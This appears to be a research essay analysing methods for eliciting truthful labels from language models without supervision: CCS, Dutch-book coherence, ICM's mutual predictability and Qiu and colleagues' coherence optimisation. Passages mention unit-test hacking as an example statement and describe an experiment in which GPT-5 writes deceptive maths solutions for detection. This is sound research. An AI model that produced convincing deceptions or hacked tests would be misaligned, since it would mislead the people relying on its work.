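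Mathematics is the favourable case for consistency constraints. Burns and colleagues give "Is 22+59=237?" as an example question for their method, and the axioms of arithmetic leave only the answer "no". A search that enforced every consequence of those axioms would get such questions right without being given the answers. But working out the consequences can be as hard as solving the problem directly.

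Entailments also make false views harder to maintain. To keep believing that whales are fish, Alice needs matching opinions about milk, lungs and evolution, and a real person would probably be inconsistent somewhere. So a long list of connected questions may well favour truth over the mistakes people actually make. It gives less protection against a carefully worked-out falsehood, or against one with few connections to other beliefs, such as a mistake about which city is a country's capital.

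### Implication alone, and Carnap's problem

The entailment rule is weak on its own because it only forbids labelling a premise true and its conclusion false. Consider the chain "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Australia has a capital", "some country has a capital", in which each statement entails the next. Four of the eight labellings obey the rule: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). Labelling everything true always obeys it, since no conclusion is then false, and so does labelling everything false, since no premise is then true.

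The usual inference rules for "not", "and" and "or" only partly repair this. They rule out labelling everything false, because some statements, such as "copper conducts electricity or it doesn't", follow from no premises. But in 1943 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that they still allow a valuation on which every sentence is true, including both a sentence and its negation. An inference rule requires its conclusion to be true whenever its premises are, and this valuation meets that requirement because it makes every conclusion true.

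*Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* (Bonnay and Westerståhl, 2016) describes a second kind of deviant valuation that Carnap found. In their example, only tautologies (sentences true in every possible world) count as true. "Copper conducts electricity or it doesn't" then counts as true, although both halves count as false.

We can count these valuations for our three basic statements. If we take any set of possible worlds and label a statement true when it holds in all of them and false otherwise, the labelling obeys every inference rule, and no other labelling does. The three statements give eight possible worlds, which form 2⁸ = 256 sets. The eight sets with one member give the possible worlds themselves. The empty set gives a labelling in which every statement is true. Each of the remaining 247 sets gives a labelling in which some statement and its negation are both false, much like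 the beliefs of someone who hasn't made up their mind.

Carnap proposed a repair for each kind. According to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), rules of refutation, which specify sentences to reject, remove the valuation on which everything is true. Carnap's "junctives" remove the second kind by, in effect, letting an inference have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true. Later logicians treated rejection as a basic act alongside assertion. Anyone who asserts "not A" must then reject A, and vice versa. If rejecting a statement means labelling it 0, this gives l(not A) = 1 − l(A). The consistency term in the CCS loss enforces this equation, so CCS already includes the repair.

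In a review of Carnap's book, Alonzo Church objected that the new rules were "a concealed use of semantics". They fix the meaning of "not" only for someone who already understands rejection, just as a conjunction fixes the sign only for someone who already understands "and". In response, Bonnay and Westerståhl make the semantic assumptions explicit. They assume that the label of a compound depends only on the labels of its parts, and that at least one sentence is false. The valuation that accepts only tautologies violates the first assumption, because it labels both "copper conducts electricity" and "copper conducts electricity and it doesn't" false but gives their negations different labels. The valuation that accepts everything violates the second. The two assumptions and the usual inference rules together leave only the ordinary truth tables.

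Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, note that the quantifiers "all" and "some" also have deviant interpretations compatible with their rules. Bonnay and Westerståhl rule these out by further assuming that logical words treat all objects alike. Even a complete solution to Carnap's problem, however, only cuts the 256 labellings back to eight, because it settles what "not" and "or" mean but not factual questions such as what the capital of Australia is.

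### Probabilities and Dutch books

When labels are probabilities, the counterpart of obeying the truth tables is coherence. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 what this allows. Give each possible world w a weight π(w) of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a statement s is the total weight of the worlds in which s is true:

p(s) = Σ π(w) · w(s)

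where w(s) is 1 if s is true in w and 0 otherwise. Probabilities are coherent exactly when some choice of weights produces them. Putting half the weight on the truth and half on Alice's world gives copper a probability of 1, and gives 0.5 to whales, to Canberra and to "copper and whales". Moving from labels to probabilities therefore adds survivors instead of removing them. There are now infinitely many, filling a region whose corners are the eight possible worlds. A confidence requirement like the one in CCS pushes towards the corners, but coherence gives no reason to prefer one corner to another.

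De Finetti's test for coherence treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of trades at those prices that makes a profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model that forecast a stock's return in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. A bettor can buy the first two tickets for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167.

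| Return | Tickets bought pay | Ticket sold costs | Profit including prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0334 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.0334 |

By de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. One direction is simple. If the prices come from weights π, every trade makes an average profit of zero under those weights, so no trade can make a profit in every world. We measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit when the total stake is capped at 1. In the example, trading a third of each ticket achieves this maximum, a profit of about 0.0111. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which is reached by raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount.

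Alice prices her four tickets at 1, 1, 0 and 1. Anyone who knows some geography can get Canberra tickets from her for nothing and make money. But this isn't a Dutch book, because those tickets would pay nothing if Alice's beliefs were true. Detecting her error takes knowledge of Australia, which the betting test doesn't use.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as both a measure of a model's coherence and a penalty in training. Because the theorem works in both directions, a model that passes this test also passes every other test of coherence on the same answers, so further coherence tests would add no information about them. Andrews acknowledges that the probabilities behind a coherent model could be arbitrary, and Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will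 rise by exactly 150 percent.

Current models are not fully coherent. Across 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found average guaranteed profits ranging from 0.002 per unit staked, for GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Asking it all 14 questions about a stock at once removed nearly all of its incoherence. The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so coherence can help indicate which model to trust. The theorem doesn't imply this correlation, which probably arises because more capable models do better at both.

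### What the checks can detect

The same rules can reveal errors where nobody knows the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied them to chess, where programs have long been better than people. They checked whether an engine's evaluation of a position stays the same in four situations:

- after the only legal move;
- after the engine's own recommended move;
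- after rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling;
- after exchanging the situations of White and Black.

Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, was consistent most of the time, but in one of the worst cases its estimates of the winning chances on two effectively identical boards differed by 69 percent. Such a violation proves that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, though not which one. Passing all four checks doesn't prove that an engine's evaluations are right, since an engine that called every position a draw would pass them. The rules of chess determine the right evaluation of every position, as the axioms of arithmetic determine sums, but the checks cover only a few of the consequences of those rules.

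Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, and compared each decision with those for versions of the same suspect who had a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases the model refused a suspect bail but granted it to a version with a worse record. A model that refused everyone would have no such violations, and neither would a model that decided on age alone, because the comparisons kept demographic details fixed.

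Their forecasting checks covered negation, paraphrases, Bayes' rule, and quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut its rate of serious negation violations from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. It didn't help with the other rules. Serious violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent for paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 percent for Bayes' rule. GPT-4 is an old model and the samples were small, but the results fit the general point that each rule removes only the labellings that violate it.

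*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extends the list to ten checks. We can use its formulas to work out which uninformative forecasts pass. The table covers a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything, and one who starts from coherent forecasts and replaces every probability p with 1 − p. It leaves out special cases, such as two probabilities that happen to be equal.

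| Check | Rule | 50 percent for everything | Coherent forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(P) + p(not P) = 1 | passes | passes |
| Paraphrase | p(P) = p(Q) if P and Q mean the same | passes | passes |
| Consequence | p(P) ≤ p(Q) if P entails Q | passes | fails |
| And-or | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P or Q) + p(P and Q) | passes | passes |
| And | p(P and Q) is at most the smaller of p(P) and p(Q), and at least p(P) + p(Q) − 1 | passes | fails |
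| Or | p(P or Q) is at least the larger of p(P) and p(Q), and at most p(P) + p(Q) | passes | fails |
| But | p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q and not P) | fails | fails |
| Conditional | p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(P and Q) | fails | fails |
| Double conditional | p(P) × p(Q given P) × p(R given P and Q) = p(P and Q and R) | fails | fails |
| Expected evidence | p(P) = p(P given Q) × p(Q) + p(P given not Q) × p(not Q) | passes | fails |

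Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. According to the formulas, it also passes four others. It would also pass all three tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which check whether a model's probabilities stay the same when an event is described differently, are no higher for an event than for a broader one that includes it, and add up to 1 for an event and its complement.

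Paleka and colleagues expect that it is hard to satisfy many different checks without a consistent model of the world. That is plausible, but the model need not describe our world, since a forecaster who is certain of everything that is true in Alice's world passes all ten checks.

Their experimental results agree with this. Violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, so the check distinguished better forecasters from worse ones quite well. They then built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they are consistent. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on the other checks.

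### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes training a language model against an adversary that looks for Dutch books, and penalizing the model by the adversary's guaranteed profit. Checking full coherence is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of statements grows. The adversary therefore uses only books with at most k statements. With k = 2, it can bet on a statement and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same statement. Conjunctions and chains of comparisons require k = 3.

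This restriction misses some incoherence. Suppose a model is certain that A and B have different truth values, that B and C have different truth values, and that A and C have different truth values. Any two of these claims can be true together, so no set of bets on only two of them guarantees a profit. But all three can't be true, so someone who sells the model a ticket on each claim, priced at 1 and paying 1 if the claim is true, receives 3 and pays out at most 2.

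The proposal also requires a model to give the same probability however a question is phrased. Dragonevskiy shows why ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Suppose two authors with different styles each write half of the training text, and one asserts a statement that the other denies. A model that imitates them perfectly might give the statement a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. Its answers within each style are coherent, but a bettor can buy a bet on the statement at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the statement is true. More text of the same kind would not change this. Penalising the difference removes models that switch between a truthful author and Alice, but not a model that answers as Alice in every style.

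In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts with known answers and added a penalty for books with k = 2. Negation incoherence on new statements fell from 0.237 in the original model to 0.003, but two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that runs failed in two ways. Either the probabilities all moved to 0.5, or they became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. We would expect both from an objective that any coherent set of probabilities satisfies. In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy also scored the model against known answers on the statements used for the bets, and eight of ten runs met the experiment's stability criterion. Dragonevskiy accepts that "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books", and that knowledge has to come from the known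 answers.

A low incoherence score can be misleading even without any training against a bettor. In Dragonevskiy's initial measurements, the larger Qwen2.5-7B did better than SmolLM3-3B on Dutch books alone, with a median incoherence of 0.0001 compared with 0.019. But the Qwen model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost every type of question, while SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, as a sensible forecaster should be.

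## Mutual predictability and the choice between coherent concepts

Alice's labelling satisfies the logical rules as well as the true one does. ICM, the search method of Wen and colleagues, also requires that a language model be able to predict each label from all the others. The model was trained on a lot of text about whales and Australia, so its predictions could separate labellings that satisfy the rules equally well. They do separate some, but the score can fail to reflect how much more probable one coherent view is than another under the model.

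### ICM's score and search

ICM starts from a set of unlabelled claims. In the arithmetic task, each claim is a maths problem with a proposed solution, followed by "I think this Claim is" and a space for "True" or "False". To measure mutual predictability, Wen and colleagues put the other labelled claims into the prompt as examples and read off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the logarithms:

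P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so zero is the top score. A labelling reaches it only if the model is certain of each label given the rest.

The full score also counts I(D), the number of times two labels break a logical rule:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

Under the rules, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which gives the rules very little weight. Even if I(D) counts an inconsistent pair twice, once in each order, the pair lowers U by about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.50 to 0.48. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many inconsistencies, so their search also repairs them directly.

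Nobody can score every labelling of a thousand claims. ICM instead begins with about eight randomly labelled claims and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, with or without a label, favouring unlabelled claims that share a logical rule with labelled ones.
2. Give it the label that the model considers more likely in view of the current labels.
3. If two labels now break a rule, try the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
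4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks from 10 to 0.01 as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape poor labellings early on. The search often got stuck when it started with every claim labelled, whether the labels were random or the model's initial predictions.

### A ranking and its reverse

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

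1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works. The logical rule requires 1 and 2 to have opposite labels, and likewise 3 and 4. Four of the 16 labellings obey it.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Labelled more harmless |
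|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | honesty, correct code |
| True, False, True, False | lying, hacking tests |
| False, True, True, False | honesty, hacking tests |
| True, False, False, True | lying, correct code |

According to Wen and colleagues, the first labelling scores highly because the model can predict statements 2 and 4 from each other, and assigns a higher probability to both being true than to both being false. The last two labellings are hard to predict because they mix good and bad conduct. The second is as orderly as the first, but it ranks everything the wrong way round.

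Adding more rules about rankings would not distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Any complete ranking without ties can be reversed by putting a above b whenever b was above a. The reversed ranking never puts both a above b and b above a, because the original never did. It is also transitive. If it puts a above b and b above c, then the original had c above b and b above a, and therefore c above a, so the reversed ranking puts a above c. There are n! ways to rank n items, and each obeys the same rules as its reverse. Conjunctions could expose a global flip because they treat true and false differently, but comparisons have no such asymmetry.

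Only the model's existing associations with words such as "harmless" and "True" can separate the two rankings. If the statements said "harmful" instead, we would want the opposite labels for the same comparisons.

These associations are strong in small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters a few examples with systematically wrong labels, such as "negative" for favourable film reviews. With eight examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of reviews was 47.4 percent, against 92.5 percent with correctly labelled examples. A model that had learned the reversal would have been wrong almost every time, but this one was wrong about half the time. It could not predict reversed labels well from other reversed labels, so the reversed labelling should score poorly. (Krishna Kumar emphasises a "semantic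 override rate" of exactly zero, but with two labels this is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the correct label and its opposite.)

Larger models may offer less protection against a reversed ranking. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that small models barely changed their predictions when given examples with flipped labels, while the largest followed the examples and fell well below 50 percent accuracy. A model that is better at picking up an unusual rule from examples can better predict the labels of a reversed ranking, which shrinks the difference in score between the reversed ranking and the original.

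### Why a concept's prior weight drops out

Alice's labelling isn't simply the truth reversed, and the language model may have learned her kind of mistake well. The following toy model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a language model predicts labels as if they follow one of several concepts, such as "what is true" or "what Alice believes". Each concept c determines a complete labelling l_c and has a positive prior weight w_c, with the weights summing to 1. Suppose also that no two of these labellings differ on exactly one item.

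Now take the labelling l_c and hide one label. Any other concept disagrees with l_c on at least two items, so it disagrees with at least one of the labels still visible. The visible labels therefore rule out every concept except c, and the model predicts the hidden label with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the same holds whichever label we hide, so

Σ log₂ P(l_c(i) | all the other labels) = 0

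Every concept gets the top score, whatever its weight. Exchanging one concept's labelling for another's is an invariance of mutual predictability.

For example, suppose a model gives the truth, (1,0,1), a weight of 0.999 and Alice's view, (1,1,0), a weight of 0.001. If we hide Alice's answer about whales, her answer about Canberra still identifies her view, so the model predicts with certainty that she calls whales fish. If we hide her answer about Canberra instead, her answer about whales identifies her view. Her labelling therefore scores zero, the same as the truth, although the model gave it only about a thousandth of the weight.

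The condition about differing on one item matters. Suppose the only alternative to the truth is (1,0,0), which is wrong only about Canberra. With the Canberra label hidden, both concepts remain possible, so the prediction depends on their weights. If the truth has weight 0.9 and the alternative 0.1, the truth scores −0.15 and the alternative −3.3. But two views of the world will rarely differ on exactly one of several hundred questions.

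Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, prove a closely related result about models that learn to fill in hidden parts of their data. In their example, the data is a mixture of code and prose. When almost all of a text is hidden, the best prediction depends on how common code is overall. Once enough is visible to identify the text as code, that proportion, the mixture weight, hardly affects the prediction. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the weight while its loss is nearly the lowest possible, and the excess loss can shrink exponentially as more of the text becomes visible. Cai and Shi call this mode blindness. They study a model that learns from data, whereas ICM chooses labels for a fixed model, but the weight drops out for the same reason. An older case from statistics is score matching, which fits a probability distribution by comparing slopes.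 *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) notes that score matching cannot detect the relative sizes of two completely separate clusters.

The weight comes back if the model has to predict some labels with little or nothing to go on. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers by taking them in order and predicting each only from the ones before it:

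χ(l) = Σ log₂ P(l(i) | l(1), …, l(i−1))

By the chain rule of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole labelling, which in the toy model is log₂ w_c. Alice's answer about copper does not lower it, since everyone agrees on copper. Her answer about whales lowers it by about 10 bits, because the model gave that answer a probability of only one in a thousand. The whale answer identifies Alice, so her answer about Canberra is then fully predictable and lowers it no further. Coherence therefore favours the truth here, but Alice's penalty stays at about 10 bits however many questions there are.

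### Crisp concepts can beat likely ones

A constant penalty matters less as the list of questions grows. Suppose each concept predicts its own labels with confidence q instead of certainty. A labelling of n items then takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. For 100 items, that is about 15.2 bits at a confidence of 0.9 and about 1.4 bits at 0.99. Suppose also that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of truth and that the two labellings differ on many items.

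| Concept | Prior odds | Confidence in each label | Mutual predictability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 | 0.9 | −15.2 | −15.2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0.99 | −1.4 | −11.4 |

The rival wins on both scores. Each extra item multiplies its odds by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so 100 items multiply them by about 13,800, which outweighs the odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Under coherence, the rival takes the lead at the 73rd item.

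This is worrying because a model's grasp of the truth is least certain on hard questions. Whether an answer sounds cheerful, or what a familiar kind of person would say, may be much easier to predict. The easiest concept to predict is "label everything true", since every label is the same.

Qiu and colleagues give a similar example about sauces, though they use it to explain coherence rather than to criticise it. In a simplified version, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest divide evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5 percent each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, each by 35 to 30 percent. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because each answer predicts the other with certainty.

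### ICM's results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with known answers: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). They used ICM to label between 2,048 and 2,560 examples per task, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on those labels, and measured accuracy on new examples. The table includes CCS for comparison.

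| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The reference labels are the correct answers for the first two tasks. For Alpaca, they are the judgements of one human annotator per example, while the test used the majority view of four annotators. CCS still did much worse, even though its figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings.

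Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model built on Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues took correct labels, introduced random errors until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels, and compared the two sets as examples in prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's mistakes reflect a coherent concept rather than random error. That concept is close to the truth on these tasks, and may be even closer to the model's understanding.

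"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on a task designed to make it fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always labelled the "correct" preference. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The sun rule is simple enough that a model could probably predict each label from the others, so this labelling may well have had a good score. But nothing steered ICM towards that rule, and the words "better poem" suggest other criteria.

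Without the logical rules, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example, which is the crispest concept in the toy model. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most to ICM's success, and that the rules mainly prevent collapse to a single label.

Starting the search from entirely wrong labels instead of random ones also caused only a moderate loss on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model. If reversal were an exact invariance, we would expect a wrong start to often lead to the reversed labelling. The meanings of "true" and "false" seem to have moved the search back toward the correct labels, as we would expect from Krishna Kumar's results for a model of this size. A harder test would use a larger model and a longer list of wrong labels.

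### Which part of ICM does the work?

Later experiments suggest that mutual predictability accounts for less of the improvement. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measured how much simpler methods could close the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. A few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of this gap. On Alpaca, accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Much of the gap therefore came from the model not understanding the format or the task, which even randomly labelled examples helped correct.

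Their best simple method has the model label some claims, enforces the logical rules, and uses the results as examples for the next round. It closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap without computing mutual predictability, although Shrivastava and colleagues note that labelling each claim in light of earlier labels tends to raise mutual predictability anyway. In the comments on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, one of ICM's co-authors says they have become more sceptical that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". They had also tried a version of the idea on probes, where it performed about as well as CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that for a probe, mutual predictability rewards confident separation of the data, much like the confidence term in CCS.

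The TruthfulQA result has a further problem. The paper describes its consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule that Wen and colleagues actually applied used the correct labels: two answers to a question had to get the same label if both were correct or both were wrong, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset counts all four as wrong, so they must all get the same label. A model that confidently labels one of them as wrong then gets the correct labels for the other three. In the terms used here, the rule contains an anchor. This leak of label information probably doesn't explain most of the 90.9 percent, since accuracy fell only moderately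 without the rule, but it makes the comparison with correct labels less impressive.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60 percent. Someone using ICM without the correct labels couldn't have stopped at the peak, because they would have had no way to measure accuracy. None of these datasets contains the more salient distractions that Canavan and colleagues built into theirs.

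Another reader who replicated ICM credits logical consistency and the words in the prompt, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". This reader regularly asked the system to explain its labels. On TruthfulQA, the system described one group as factually correct and the other as myths and misconceptions. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it put restraint and self-care on one side, and assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end on the other. That is a reasonable way to sort dilemmas, but there are many others, and the score doesn't show that this one is right.

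### Supervision inside the pretrained model

Qiu and colleagues argue that a method without labels can match training on correct labels because the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They treat debate between two copies of a model as maximising coherence exactly, and ICM and repeated self-labelling as maximising it approximately. The coherence of a set of answers is minus the number of bits needed to write them down in a code based on the model's predictions, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description. This assumes that the number of bits doesn't depend on the order of the questions, which is only roughly true of real language models.

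Their main theorem is about a learner who has N correctly labelled examples. The learner chooses the complete set of answers with the best accuracy on those examples, minus a penalty for answers that take many bits to describe under a prior P. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the following form, which holds with probability 1 − δ when δ is very small:

accuracy ≥ average accuracy under Q − a − b × (H[Q] + KL[Q‖P])

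Here Q is any probability distribution over sets of answers, and H[Q] is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. KL[Q‖P] measures how badly P approximates Q, and is zero when they are the same. The positive numbers a and b depend on N and δ but not on the prior. The published formula has the wrong sign in front of H[Q], but this doesn't change which prior is best. If the correct answers are drawn from Q, the guarantee is strongest when P is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation anyone has.

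They caution that raising a lower bound on accuracy may not improve accuracy itself, and that the bound describes unusually bad outcomes rather than typical ones. They have not compared coherence with other penalties experimentally.

The bound can also be very loose. In the toy model, the true labels have a log loss of 0.152 bits per question at a confidence of 0.9. The accuracy guaranteed by a related bound from the same paper is then at most 22 percent, even with as many labelled samples as there are questions. Neither bound gives any guarantee without labelled examples, and ICM uses none.

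Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture to cover that case. It proposes that maximising coherence alone, relative to a pretrained model, amounts to the same thing as the labelled procedure, as long as the number of unlabelled questions is chosen well. The idea comes from an identity that follows from the chain rule:

log P(answers | training data) + log P(training data) = log P(answers) + log P(training data | answers)

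Because the second term is fixed, choosing the answers that a trained model considers most likely is the same as choosing answers that are short to describe and make the training data easy to predict. The last term then takes the place of accuracy on labelled examples. To get from this identity to the conjecture, Qiu and colleagues assume without proof that a model's total loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors, and that averages over questions converge as the number of questions grows. They call the argument heuristic and don't rely on it elsewhere.

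Even if the conjecture is correct, much depends on the training data. The theorem favours a prior close to the distribution of correct answers, but pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of text that people write, including their misconceptions. We agree that the supervision is in the prior, but some of it is therefore supervision in what people say rather than in what is correct.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could find a conspiracy theory. They reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and so start with much lower coherence, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out one answer. They also give a condition for success, which is that the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. This condition is too weak to guarantee that maximising coherence returns the truth. In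 the toy model with 100 items, the condition holds because an average draw takes about 47 bits and the truth only 15.2, but maximising coherence still selects the rival, which takes 11.4.

### What happens when models maximise coherence

One of their experiments is quite encouraging. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and others meant to be incorrect but convincing. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them in groups of about five related problems. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones gained more from being read together, so a score based on that gain separated the two better. True solutions to related problems tend to support each other, and deceptive solutions lack that support when each is written separately.

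Qiu and colleagues go further and wrongly equate being plausible across many related contexts with being truthful. GPT-5 was told to be convincing, not to build a single false theory that fits all five problems. Alice's answers fit together, but so would those of a more careful liar. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would carry over to deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

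They also tried to improve a model by maximising coherence. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly resampled some of its answers using the others as examples. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds. Individual runs peaked at 46 percent on average, around the 20th round, but part of the gap between 46 and 36 percent is noise, because choosing each run's best round favours rounds that scored high by chance. In a repeat, the average over all runs fell only from 45.7 percent at its best to 44.9 at the end. Accuracy on new problems rose from about 30 to 38 percent.

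In early versions, some runs collapsed when the model drew answers based only on its latest ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these runs over-optimised, moving towards a narrow set of answers with high coherence but low accuracy. They reduced the problem by drawing from an equal mixture of the model's current predictions and its initial ones.

A separate test shows what a collapse can look like. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from somebody who had just lost their job, and redrew its answers over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as an invitation to explore "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they picked this setup because the effect was especially clear, and that two others gave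 similar but less consistent results. In this case, the emotional style took over even though it began with only a quarter of the questions.

Qiu and colleagues suggest limiting over-optimisation by stopping early, using fewer questions, or making the sampling more random. They would choose the amount of each by checking when accuracy or readability begins to fall. Measuring coherence can't show when this happens, so the check requires known answers or people reading the output.

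## Agreement among several judges

Trusting only what several judges agree on does not rule out answers that are coherent and wrong. A judge can be a person, a model, or one of many answers sampled from the same model. Agreement is also a score computed only from the labels, and it does not change under the global flip, which reverses every label.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose two judges label the same statements true or false. One is right with probability a and the other with probability b, for true and false statements alike, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

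ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two judges answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Two judges who are each 80 percent accurate agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time, and so do two who are each 20 percent accurate. Many other pairs of accuracies also give 68 percent, such as 90 and 72.5 percent.

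A third judge removes these other pairs. Write α = 2a − 1 for a judge's edge over guessing, which runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and β and γ for the edges of the other two. Then

2 × (agreement of the first two judges) − 1 = αβ

and likewise for the other pairs. The three products give each edge up to its sign, since

α² = (αβ)(αγ) / (βγ)

For example, if the three pairs agree 74, 58 and 56 percent of the time, the products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so α² = 0.64. The first judge is therefore either 90 or 10 percent accurate, which makes the three accuracies either (90, 80, 60) or (10, 20, 40). The calculation fails only if a judge is exactly 50 percent accurate, because some products are then zero. If all three pairs agree 68 percent of the time, the judges are either all 80 percent accurate or all 20 percent accurate. The majority vote is then right either 89.6 or 10.4 percent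 of the time, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

If we assume that most judges beat chance, we can choose between the two solutions, because exactly one of them satisfies that assumption. This works even if one judge is usually wrong. For example, accuracies of 90, 80 and 30 percent satisfy the assumption, while the flipped accuracies of 10, 20 and 70 percent do not. The assumption is an anchor because agreement data cannot confirm it.

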